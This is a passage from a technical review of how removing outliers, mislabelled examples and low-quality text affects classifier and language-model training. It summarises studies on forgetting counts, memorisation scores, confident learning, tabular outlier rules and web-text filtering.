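Cho and colleagues got a better result from the forgetting count than Freese and Theunissen did. With 20% wrong labels, training on the most-forgotten half of CIFAR-100 gave 67.5% accuracy, slightly above the 65.3% from all the data. One possible reason for the difference is that Freese and Theunissen gave an infinite score to any example the network never got right, so those examples were removed last. A plain count gives them zero, since the network cannot forget what it never learned, and so removes them early.

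Freese and Theunissen attribute the success or failure of pruning to three factors, including redundancy and problematic samples such as mislabeled examples. When the labels were correct, the data was redundant enough that they could delete about 40% of the artificial data, 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss. On CIFAR-10, deleting examples by score beat deleting them at random by only about two percentage points.

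The value of an example also depends on which others remain. When nearly all the data was deleted, choosing examples at random worked better than using either score, and keeping the examples scored least important worked better than keeping those scored most important. An example of an ordinary barn owl is dispensable among a thousand others but not when it is the last one. A filter that ranks the data only once and deletes in that order can therefore make a common kind of example rare and still keep deleting it.

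### Why real errors are harder to find

Most of these results come from labels that the researchers changed at random, and Freese and Theunissen warn that such tests may be too optimistic. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of label noise. In the first, called completely random, every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. In the second, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class, and in the third it also depends on the example itself. Slips of the finger are noise of the first kind and are probably easy to fix, but errors on pictures that people find hard are of the third kind and seem harder to fix.

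A random flip in a dataset of 100 classes might label a clear photograph of an owl "tractor", and a decent model will give that label a probability near zero. A tired labeller is more likely to call a blurred owl a hawk. The model may find the picture just as confusing and give "hawk" a fairly high probability, so the detector misses the error. Researchers sometimes imitate such mistakes by training a classifier and changing labels mostly to the classes it confuses with the true one, as in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026). The risk of a wrong label still depends only on the true class, so a sharp photograph of an owl is as likely to be mislabelled as a blurred one. Confident learning makes the same assumption.

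*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) is the most thorough study of real errors. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the archives of American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, using written criteria that the original dataset lacked, and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the categories, and most of the others belonged in a different one.

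Larson and Leach conclude that an automatic detector could not have replaced this review. Confident learning, the area under the margin and rankings by loss all evaluate a label using the predictions of a model trained on the same set of labels, so they rely on errors being rare.

The label errors in RVL-CDIP were frequent and often of the same kind. Almost a third of the pages labelled "letter" had the wrong label, and of those that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on such data learns to classify these memos as letters and gives the wrong label a high probability. An extreme case is the pages containing only a notice that an image is not available online, most of which are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Comparing predictions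 with labels would flag the 11 pages with other labels and pass the 43 labelled "advertisement", although none of the 54 is an advertisement.

Some of these errors depend on how the reviewers classified borderline pages. Larson and Leach say that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear even under their own criteria. Reviewers agreed substantially on a sample of 1,500 pages (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

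Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, compared artificial and real errors on the same dataset of questions that people typed into Google and short answers from Wikipedia. They ranked the examples by self-influence, which estimates, without retraining, how much worse the model would do on an example if it had not trained on it. When they shuffled a tenth of the answers, 94% of the shuffled examples were in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% were in the top 20%.

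Experts had checked 205 questions by hand. The questions with wrong answers mostly ranked in the middle or lower, and none was in the top 20%. A developer who tuned the filter on shuffled answers and then deleted the top 20% would have removed none of these errors. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the audit of scanned pages.

Self-influence also depends on the model. Two sizes of the same language model had 42% to 68% of their highest-scoring tenth of examples in common, depending on which layers the calculation used. An example that is an outlier for one model may be ordinary for a larger one.

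### Down-weighting and learned curricula

When a filter can't be sure whether an example is an error, a developer can down-weight it instead of deleting it. This did not do well in the one direct comparison that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang report in *Confident Learning*. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.4% with ordinary training, 78.1% with an older method that reweights the loss, and 91.1% after deleting the flagged examples. With 40% wrong labels, the figures were 60.2%, 60.5% and 86.7%.

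The comparison somewhat favours deletion, because Northcutt and colleagues also used a second noise-resistant training method on the cleaned data. The errors were also artificial, and CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare kinds of example. It still suggests that when a fifth of the labels are wrong and easy to find, letting them influence training at all harms the model.

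A learned curriculum changes the weights given to training examples as training proceeds. Bejan and colleagues sorted the data by self-influence and divided it into 10 or 25 equal groups. At each step an algorithm chose a group, trained the model on a batch from it and measured how much this helped, for example by how far the loss fell. Over time it chose the helpful groups more often but kept trying the others. The developer doesn't need to choose a cut-off, and no example is permanently removed.

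The table compares this with a fixed cut-off. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and F1 combines precision and recall. Higher is better for both.

| Task | All data | Fixed cut-off | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, trained on noisy web text (BLEU) | 21.4 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Google questions (F1) | 64.0 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments (F1) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.6 |

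On the web text, the best cut-off deleted 90% of the data, and the curriculum soon settled on nearly the same choice. On the Google questions, which are fairly clean, the cut-off was slightly harmful and the curriculum made almost no difference. The gain on toxic comments was larger but fragile, because it came from using 10 groups, and with 25 groups the score was only 67.6. On a fourth dataset, of carefully written trivia questions, the curriculum brought no meaningful gain. The curriculum therefore seems safer than a cut-off when the developer doesn't know how noisy the data are, but not much better when the right cut-off is known.

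### Relabelling and collecting more examples

Relabelling needs a reliable source of new labels, and the model that flagged the examples is a poor source. Of the 5,440 flagged ImageNet images in Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's study, workers preferred the model's label for 1,428 and the original for 2,524. Automatic relabelling would have made more labels wrong than it corrected, and it would have removed the aeroplane label from the cockpit photograph.

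Relabelling by people works better. Larson and Leach retrained their models on a corrected version of the scanned pages, with misfiled pages moved to their proper category and pages that fitted no category removed. They tested the models on 1,002 documents from outside the tobacco archive, so that a model could not gain just by matching the corrections to its own test set. A simple classifier using both the text and the image of each page improved from 89.8% to 97.3%, and one using only the text improved from 84.6% to 85.7%.

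The work took seven volunteers two years. A detector can reduce this work by choosing which examples people review. In the ten test sets, confident learning often cut the number needing review by 90%. A detector helps less than it appears to when errors are systematic, because reviewers never see the errors it misses.

Seedat and colleagues suggest collecting more examples of the same kind when an example is correct but rare. None of these detection studies tested this remedy, but the reasoning follows from how detectors work. With twenty more correctly labelled snowy owls in the dataset, a model could learn what they look like, and the original would stop looking like a mistake. If the flagged picture were really a mislabelled gull, a search for similar pictures would turn up gulls, and the wrong label would become easier to spot. Someone who can recognise a snowy owl must label the new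 pictures, though, and for many rare kinds such a person, or the pictures themselves, may be hard to find.

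## What happens to a classifier's accuracy when unusual examples are removed

None of the detectors in the last section separates errors cleanly from rare examples, so a real filter deletes some of both. To test directly whether this helps, researchers delete the flagged examples, train a new model on the rest and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on everything. Careful researchers also train a third model after deleting the same number of examples at random, because a fall in accuracy might otherwise only mean that the model had less data.

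### Deleting the images a network memorises

Feldman and Zhang ran this experiment to test Feldman's long-tail theory. They first had to find the memorised images, which is hard because a single training run depends too much on chance to show the effect of one image. Carlini and colleagues had left out MNIST images one at a time and found no statistically significant change in the prediction for any test image. Measuring each image's effect reliably in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs.

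Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. For CIFAR-100, about 2,800 networks were trained on any given image and about 1,200 were not. The image's memorisation score is how much more often the first group labels it correctly than the second.

The same networks can also be used to measure the influence of a training image on a test image. Suppose that 90% of the networks trained with a certain image of a snowy owl recognise a particular snowy owl in the test set, compared with 60% of the networks trained without it. The influence is the difference, 0.3.

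On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore helped accuracy more than average, even though some were mislabelled or highly ambiguous. Feldman and Zhang think this is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing.

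The 0.8-point difference is modest for some 400,000 images, and it is a net figure. Deleting the valid images presumably lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 points, and deleting the wrong ones may have reversed some of that loss.

In a more targeted second experiment, Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. They then deleted every training image in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and compared accuracy over 100 training runs.

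| Training data | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the 888 influenced images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.06% | 72.14% |
| Without the influential images | 73.52% | 45.38% |

Deleting the memorised images lowered overall test accuracy by 2.54 points, with the 888 test images accounting for 2.38 of them. Accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by less than 0.2 points. The deletion mainly hurt predictions for similar images, as Feldman's theory assumes. If fitting the memorised images had been harming the network's other predictions, accuracy on the 9,112 should have risen.

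Feldman and Zhang report no random control for this experiment, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Networks trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-100 averaged 72.3% accuracy, so removing 15,000 random images lowered accuracy by a little under 4 points. At that rate, removing 1,000 random images would lower it by about a quarter of a point, a tenth of the drop from removing the influential ones.

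The experiment overstates how much accuracy an ordinary filter would lose. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on these same test images, so a large loss was expected. Near-duplicates in CIFAR-100 probably also account for part of the 2.54-point loss. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs in the same series. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs of training and test images looked alike without coming from the same series.

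Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each subset, which cut the training time by a factor of 720. They found 38 images with a score above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the full network. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of the same class.

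### Deleting typical images instead

Other researchers ranked the images by difficulty and deleted the easiest first. For this purpose, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced the forgetting count, the number of times an image goes from correctly classified to misclassified during training. Over five training runs, networks learned 31% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 92% of the MNIST ones without ever misclassifying them afterwards. These images were obvious ones, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten had unusual features or confusing backgrounds.

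Toneva and colleagues deleted the least forgotten images first and retrained from scratch. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 or 80% of MNIST with almost no loss in accuracy, whereas deleting CIFAR-10 images at random lowered accuracy quickly. Forgetting counts from a smaller network also worked for a larger one, which kept nearly all its accuracy after they used those counts to delete 30% of the images.

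In another test, Toneva and colleagues took their ranking of CIFAR-10 images by how often networks had forgotten them, deleted a block of 5,000, and trained on the other 45,000. They repeated this with blocks further up the ranking. Deleting images that had been forgotten more often hurt accuracy more, except at the very top of the ranking, where the damage was smaller again. They suggest that some of the most forgotten images are harmful outliers or have wrong labels. When they gave a fifth of the images random labels, the mislabelled ones were the most forgotten, and none of them was among the never-forgotten.

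Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked more closely at the top of the ranking. Their EL2N score measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the recorded label, which counts as 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, averaged over several networks early in training. If a network gives a barn owl labelled "owl" probabilities of 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 each for "heron" and "gull", the score is √(0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.12. A heron mislabelled "owl" that gets 0.01 for "owl", 0.98 for "heron" and 0.01 for "gull" scores 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.41.

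Training on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did as well as training on all of it, or slightly better. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues could drop the lowest-scoring quarter and lose at most about a point of accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when they kept only a small, very hard fraction, which they suspect leaves out whole subpopulations. An early version of the paper also reported that a related score worked before any training, but they withdrew that result because it came from a software bug.

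Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images, in a window that they slid from the easiest images towards the hardest. Accuracy rose as the images got harder, but fell once the window included the very hardest. The best window left out roughly the 500 hardest images, or 1% of the dataset. Some of those images showed objects from odd angles or against non-standard backgrounds, and others were unrepresentative of their class or wrongly labelled. After they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images.

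This is probably the best evidence from images that deleting a few extreme examples can help even when nobody has deliberately corrupted the labels. But the effect was smaller when Paul and colleagues kept more of the data, and an ordinary outlier filter keeps nearly all of it. They advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set, meaning labelled data held back from training to choose settings such as how many examples to exclude. The validation set would also have to contain the rare kinds of image that users care about, or tuning on it would favour deleting them.

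Paul and colleagues deleted different images from those Feldman and Zhang deleted, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorisation scores and either EL2N scores or forgetting counts. An image can have a high EL2N score because networks are slow to learn it early in training, even if they would eventually learn it from similar images without memorising it.

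### Typical and unusual subsets of the same size

Carlini and colleagues compared training on the most typical images with training on the least typical ones. They ranked the images by how much an attacker would have to alter each one to make a network misclassify it, reasoning that typical images need larger changes.

With only 5,000 training images, the best images to train on depended on the dataset. For MNIST they were the least typical ones, which gave nearly 99% accuracy. For CIFAR-10 the best 5,000 started at the 60th percentile of typicality and gave 77%. In the harder datasets, about a tenth of the 5,000 least typical images were what Carlini and colleagues call memorised exceptions, which are likely to be misleading, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They also found that adding wrong labels to 10% of any 5,000-image subset lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so the exceptions could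 explain much of the poor result from training on outliers.

With small subsets, training on the least typical images gave lower accuracy than training on the same number of typical ones. It gave higher accuracy above roughly 10,000 images on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the best examples to keep also change from easy to hard as the amount of data grows.

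Networks trained on typical images were extremely accurate on typical test images, and nearly all of their loss came from unusual test images. A developer who tests only on typical images could therefore remove outliers from the training data and see no harm.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether training on typical data makes a network harder to fool. Networks trained on 5,000 typical images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 withstood larger alterations than networks trained on 5,000 mostly unusual ones. But they were only about as robust as a network trained on the entire dataset, which suggests that a developer who already has all the data gains no protection by deleting the outliers. Liu, Chen and Chen's digit classifier did become more robust than one trained on everything, though it was less accurate on unaltered images.

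Most of the deletion results so far come from MNIST and CIFAR, which have at most 60,000 training images, classes of equal or similar size and few wrong labels. Few of their outliers are errors, so these datasets favour keeping outliers. Randomly relabelling images adds errors, but they don't resemble real labelling errors, for the reasons in the last section. ImageNet is larger and has more wrong labels, and keeping its memorised images still helped accuracy, though by a smaller margin.

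### Text classifiers

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, applied Feldman and Zhang's first experiment to text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. The training sets had 6,920 to 10,000 examples. To avoid retraining the model thousands of times, they measured each example's memorisation by self-influence.

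Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative film reviews, compared with 23% in an average negative review. One highly memorised negative review praises the film's premise before condemning its screenplay. Among the sentence pairs, the model had to memorise some that relied on rare synonyms, such as "iPod" and "mp3 player", which appeared together only once in the training data.

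When Zheng and Jiang deleted the most memorised 30% of the film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 when they deleted a random 30%. This comparison supplies the random control that was missing when Bolatov and colleagues deleted memorised sentences from the same collection. The difference is small, about 13 of the 1,821 test reviews, but deleting memorised examples also lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones on the other two tasks. Both losses are small partly because DistilBERT had already been trained on English text. Zheng and Jiang also kept its first four layers fixed, which would have limited how much it could memorise.

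Results differed for error-based scores. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) adapted EL2N and a related score to fine-tuning BERT, the larger model DistilBERT derives from. Unlike with images, scores from the first steps of fine-tuning worked poorly. On some datasets, deleting the highest-scoring examples gave better accuracy than training on everything, and the paper suggests that these examples may be noise. As with images, deleting the examples with the largest errors sometimes helps, while deleting the most memorised ones usually hurts.

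### Larger networks

Developers often score examples with a small model, filter them, and train a larger model on the rest. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) measured how memorisation changes with model size. They trained networks of 8 to 110 layers on 400 random subsets of CIFAR-100, each again containing 70% of the images.

The average memorisation score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Once a network is big enough to fit all its training images, making it bigger can't improve its accuracy on them, but still improves its accuracy on images left out of training. The score measures the gap between these two accuracies, so it falls. On ImageNet, none of the networks tested could fit all the training images, and the average score kept rising with size.

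Lukasik and colleagues conclude that larger models memorise most examples less. Their own counts for CIFAR-100 are more mixed, and they depend on how large a change in the score has to be before it counts:

| Memorisation score as the network grows | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays about the same | 24% | 40% |
| Rises, then falls | 32% | 19% |
| Rises | 18% | 30% |
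| Falls | 15% | 11% |
| Other | 12% | 2% |

The total share of images with falling scores, including those whose scores rise first, is 46% with the finer threshold and 29% with the coarser one. In larger networks, more images also had scores close to 0 or 1. Becker and colleagues found the same two peaks when they repeated the measurement on CIFAR-100 in 2026.

The images whose scores kept rising tended to be mislabelled or to have more than one plausible label. The hard images with correct labels mostly fell into the other changing groups, because a larger network could learn them from the rest of the data. High memorisation scores from a large network may therefore identify errors more reliably than those from a small one, and a larger network may not need a valid rare image that a small network has to memorise. This is an inference from the scores, and Lukasik and colleagues do not test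 it with a deletion experiment.

Lukasik and colleagues found a way to reduce memorisation without deleting any training examples. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce a larger network's outputs for all the classes. Distilled networks memorised less than ordinary networks of the same size and classified new images more accurately. When a 110-layer network was distilled into a 32-layer one, 97% of the images that the small network memorised less were ones whose memorisation scores rise with network size, though such images make up only 18% of the data. Lukasik and colleagues think that distillation keeps the small network from fitting the hardest and noisiest labels, which leaves more capacity for the other examples. Distillation resembles a cautious form of relabelling, since a photograph that shows both a flower and a bee can get some probability for each.

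### Tables of numbers

Outlier removal is also routine when preparing tables, such as medical or financial records. A common method, the interquartile rule, finds the range covered by the middle half of a column's values and flags anything outside that range by more than 1.5 times its width. If the middle half of patients have a blood sugar between 80 and 110, the width is 30, so the rule flags values below 35 or above 155.

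The rule flags about 0.7% of values in a bell-shaped column, but many real columns have long tails. *Advancing Tabular Stroke Modelling Through a Novel Hybrid Architecture and Feature-Selection Synergy* (2025) describes applying the rule to 4,981 patient records used to predict strokes. The rule removed 13% of the patients, and the biggest change was in average blood sugar, where the high values disappeared. High blood sugar is a risk factor for stroke, so some of the deleted patients were probably among the most informative. If developers filter the test patients in the same way, the reported accuracy won't reflect any harm to patients like them.

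In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest comparison of cleaning methods for tabular data, using 14 real datasets and seven kinds of classifier. In the four datasets with outliers, they replaced each outlying value instead of deleting its row, using the column's mean, median or most common value, or a prediction from the rest of the data. They repeated each comparison on 20 random splits of the data and tested the differences for statistical significance, correcting for the large number of tests. The table gives the share of comparisons with each result.

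| Outlier cleaning | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 560 comparisons | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Values over three standard deviations from the mean | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Interquartile rule | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| Brain-wave dataset | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Credit dataset | 14% | 70% | 16% |

Cleaning outliers improved nearest-neighbour prediction most often, in 52% of comparisons. This method relies on distances, so one extreme value can make two otherwise similar rows look far apart. In one split of the brain-wave data, its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 95.6%. When Li and colleagues used validation data to choose both the classifier and the cleaning method, cleaning outliers significantly improved results in one of eight comparisons and made no significant difference in the other seven.

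These figures are weaker evidence about training data than they appear. Half of the comparisons kept the trained model fixed and tested whether cleaning the test data improved its predictions. The other half compared models trained on original and on cleaned data, but tested both on cleaned data with the extreme values removed, so they could not measure any benefit from learning from genuine extreme values. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern in both halves.

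Correcting labels in the training data with confident learning was no more dependable. It improved accuracy in 19% of comparisons and lowered it in 22%, mostly on datasets in which 5% of the labels in one or all of the classes had been deliberately flipped. Northcutt and colleagues saw large gains on CIFAR-10 when 20% or more of the labels were wrong.

A newer study of tabular data found that outliers can accompany better accuracy. Dapaah and Grabowski (2025), in *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, trained five kinds of classifier on each of 374 datasets for predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They modelled how accuracy varied with five problems in the data, including outliers, irrelevant columns and overlap between the classes. Overlap was the most consistently harmful. Where few columns were irrelevant, classifiers did better on datasets with more outliers, and Dapaah and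 Grabowski question the habit of removing outliers automatically. But they compared different datasets and did not delete outliers from any of them, so something else about the outlier-rich datasets could explain the pattern.

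## Whether large language models need filtered pretraining text

Developers of language models discard far more data than was removed in the image experiments in the last section. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of about 3.8 trillion tokens, only 1–2% of the original web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give these figures in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and argue that a large enough model, trained for long enough, would do better on the unfiltered text.

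Pretraining differs from image classification in two ways that matter for filtering. Web text has no separate labels that could be wrong, because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers also usually have more text than they have the compute to train on, so every junk page they include takes the place of a better one. Most of the evidence for filtering comes from developers with limited compute, and the strongest evidence against it comes from experiments that remove that limit.

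### Perplexity and token frequency

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, ran an early systematic test of perplexity filtering. They took 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed simple rules against repetition and special characters, and ranked the text by perplexity under a reference model. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of it, from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

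Keeping text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best. Training on the middle half lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. The text with the lowest perplexity made poor training data, probably because a model learns little from text that is already easy to predict. Marion and colleagues also tried the EL2N score and a memorisation score, the share of a passage's next 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the first 32. Neither beat training on the full dataset at any setting.

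Seo and colleagues tested their token-frequency filter on a mixed English corpus of 6.3 billion tokens. Each method selected half of the corpus. The table gives scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| How the half was chosen | Average | World knowledge | Common sense | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.78 | 5.52 | 0.44 | 13.22 |
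| Quality classifier | 7.09 | 6.71 | 6.11 | 11.93 |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 9.98 | 11.91 | 7.91 |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 9.53 | 11.27 | 11.13 |

These differences are small. On a test with four options per question, the averages for random selection and the token-frequency filter correspond to about 29% and 32% correct. The token-frequency filter took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 hours of GPU time. Since the control was a random half of the corpus, the experiment shows which half is best to train on, but not whether any half is better than the whole.

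By contrast, the last column of the table shows that every filter did worse than random choice on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and code, and perplexity did worst. Seo and colleagues suggest that the filters had removed some of the mathematics and programming text, which is a small part of the corpus. When they filtered a corpus made up mainly of code, both filters improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so code seems to have counted as unusual in the first corpus only because most of that corpus was prose.

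### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada and colleagues studied the effects of ranking web pages as a quality classifier does, by the ratio of a page's probability under a reference set to its probability under the crawl. They trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring fraction of a 32-trillion-token crawl, always keeping enough text that no model had to train on the same text twice.

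Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly rose as the filter became stricter. The models' loss on the reference set first fell and then rose, except when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl. If the filter worked by making the training data more like the reference set, the models should have kept getting better at predicting that set.

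The ratio explains the curve because some documents in any reference set look like ordinary web pages and so have a low ratio. A strict filter removes all the web pages that resemble these documents, so the model never learns to predict that sort of text. When Nait Saada and colleagues split a reference set into ten groups by score, the loss on the top group fell steadily as the filter got stricter, while the loss on the bottom group rose sharply.

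They attribute the better benchmark scores to the top-scoring documents, which are most similar to the benchmark questions. To test this, they used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set answered 50.1% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, while one trained on the top 1% of the crawl, ranked by a classifier that used the same set as its reference, answered 53.8%. Training on filtered text can therefore give better results than training on the reference data the filter is meant to imitate, at least on tests that resemble the text the filter favours.

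A quality classifier can also pick up accidental features of its reference set. One set had short documents, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, had already found that aggressive filtering can make a language model worse on a wide range of tasks, and suspected that strict filtering selects text that scores well on the filter's measure at the expense of what the developer wants.

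Whether filtering can improve predictions of the unfiltered text itself is a separate question. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that such a gain can come only from easier optimisation:

1. Suppose that training on the unfiltered text finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss on it.
2. No other parameters can then have a lower loss on that text, including any learned from filtered text.
3. When a model reads each document about once, its loss on the training text is close to its loss on new text from the same source, so the same holds for new text.
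4. If a model trained on filtered text still predicts unfiltered text better, training on the unfiltered text must have stopped short of the best parameters.

Real training always stops short, so such gains do occur. Marion and colleagues' result looks like one, since their test text came from the same crawl as the unfiltered data. However, their models read the data several times, and step 3 holds less well in that case.

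Nait Saada and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by shuffling the tokens in some of the documents. Models trained on mixtures with fewer shuffled documents usually predicted the more heavily shuffled mixtures better than models trained on those mixtures did. This pattern did not hold for slices of the crawl ranked by a quality classifier. Models trained on pages with middle scores predicted both the lowest-scoring 30% and the highest-scoring 5% better than models trained on those pages did, which resembles Marion and colleagues' finding about the middle of the perplexity range.

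If the gain comes from imperfect training, it should shrink as training improves. In the shuffling experiment, the range of mixtures that showed the effect did narrow as the number of training tokens grew.

### Filters and the length of training

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how the best filter changes with the length of training. They trained models to match images to captions, starting from 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A common filter keeps only the pairs whose image and caption are similar according to an existing model, which leaves about 10% of the data.

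After 128 million training samples, average accuracy on 18 tasks was 7.5% higher with filtered data than with all the data. Beyond about 450 million samples, training on all the data worked better. By then, training had used each pair around 35 times with filtering and only three or four times without it. Other filters showed the same pattern. With 32 million training samples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, and with 640 million the order reversed.

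Goyal and colleagues start from the usual formula for a model's error after n training samples,

y = a·nᵇ + d

where b is negative and d is the error that remains however long training goes on. A strongly negative b means that each new sample is worth a lot. They assume that b moves towards zero as samples repeat, halving every τ views. If b starts at −0.2 and τ is 10, it is −0.025 after 30 repeats, and further training on the same pairs does almost nothing. Good data starts with a better b but wears out sooner because there is less of it.

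The amount of training at which unfiltered data becomes better than filtered data depends on the size of the pool. Image-caption models learn by comparing every image with every caption in a batch, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues expect a larger pool to stay useful for longer. For language models, Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of computing and the best filtering cut-off once they allowed for noise. Their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and were trained without repeating text, so the study did not cover the conditions in which unfiltered data became better for the image models.

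### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues removed the limit on computing as far as they could. They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model trained on it can reach, whatever the model's size M and number of training steps N:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

Nobody can train on the whole web repeatedly, so researchers drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then applied five filters to the sample.

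| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three and some similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
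| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, some on as many as 100 billion tokens in total, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample. They judged the models by their average loss on three sets of relatively clean text: filtered English web pages, educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style articles.

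Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point earlier in training. The best loss in the experiment was 3.37, equivalent to a perplexity of 29, from the 1-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text, and loss was still falling as the models grew. By contrast, the 15-million-parameter model was still doing better with the four looser filters than on unfiltered text after 100 billion tokens, and it showed no sign of changing.

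Models trained on filtered text did better in the tests. Nearly three quarters of the sample failed the English filter, yet training on the text that passed gave the best predictions of English text. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The DCLM-Baseline version had only 14 million tokens, which may have been too small for models of several hundred million parameters. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the finding includes that effect. A developer who can train on all the data for many passes gets more from a large, unfiltered collection than from the clean part of it.

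### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then made the sample worse. In one set of experiments, they added documents of random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. In another, they added extra web pages with each page's words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of added junk, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every shuffled mixture except the largest overtook the one trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, so the shuffled pages were useful. A page with shuffled words still shows which words appear together. For example, "France" and "Paris" are on the same page even when the sentence linking them is gone.

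Random strings contain nothing useful to learn, and larger models mostly learned to ignore them. A small amount, 20% of the sample, slightly improved the results. Mohri and colleagues think the strings may have acted as regularisation, or may have helped because they resemble real text, with words of ordinary length separated by spaces.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also found that random noise raised a language model's loss by much less than its share of the data. They caution that performance on later tasks does not depend on this loss alone, so the noise may still harm it.

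These results do not contradict the experiment of Nait Saada and colleagues, in which shuffled text did harm. Nait Saada and colleagues replaced intact documents with shuffled ones, whereas Mohri and colleagues added shuffled documents and trained the model for longer.

### Why small models need the filter

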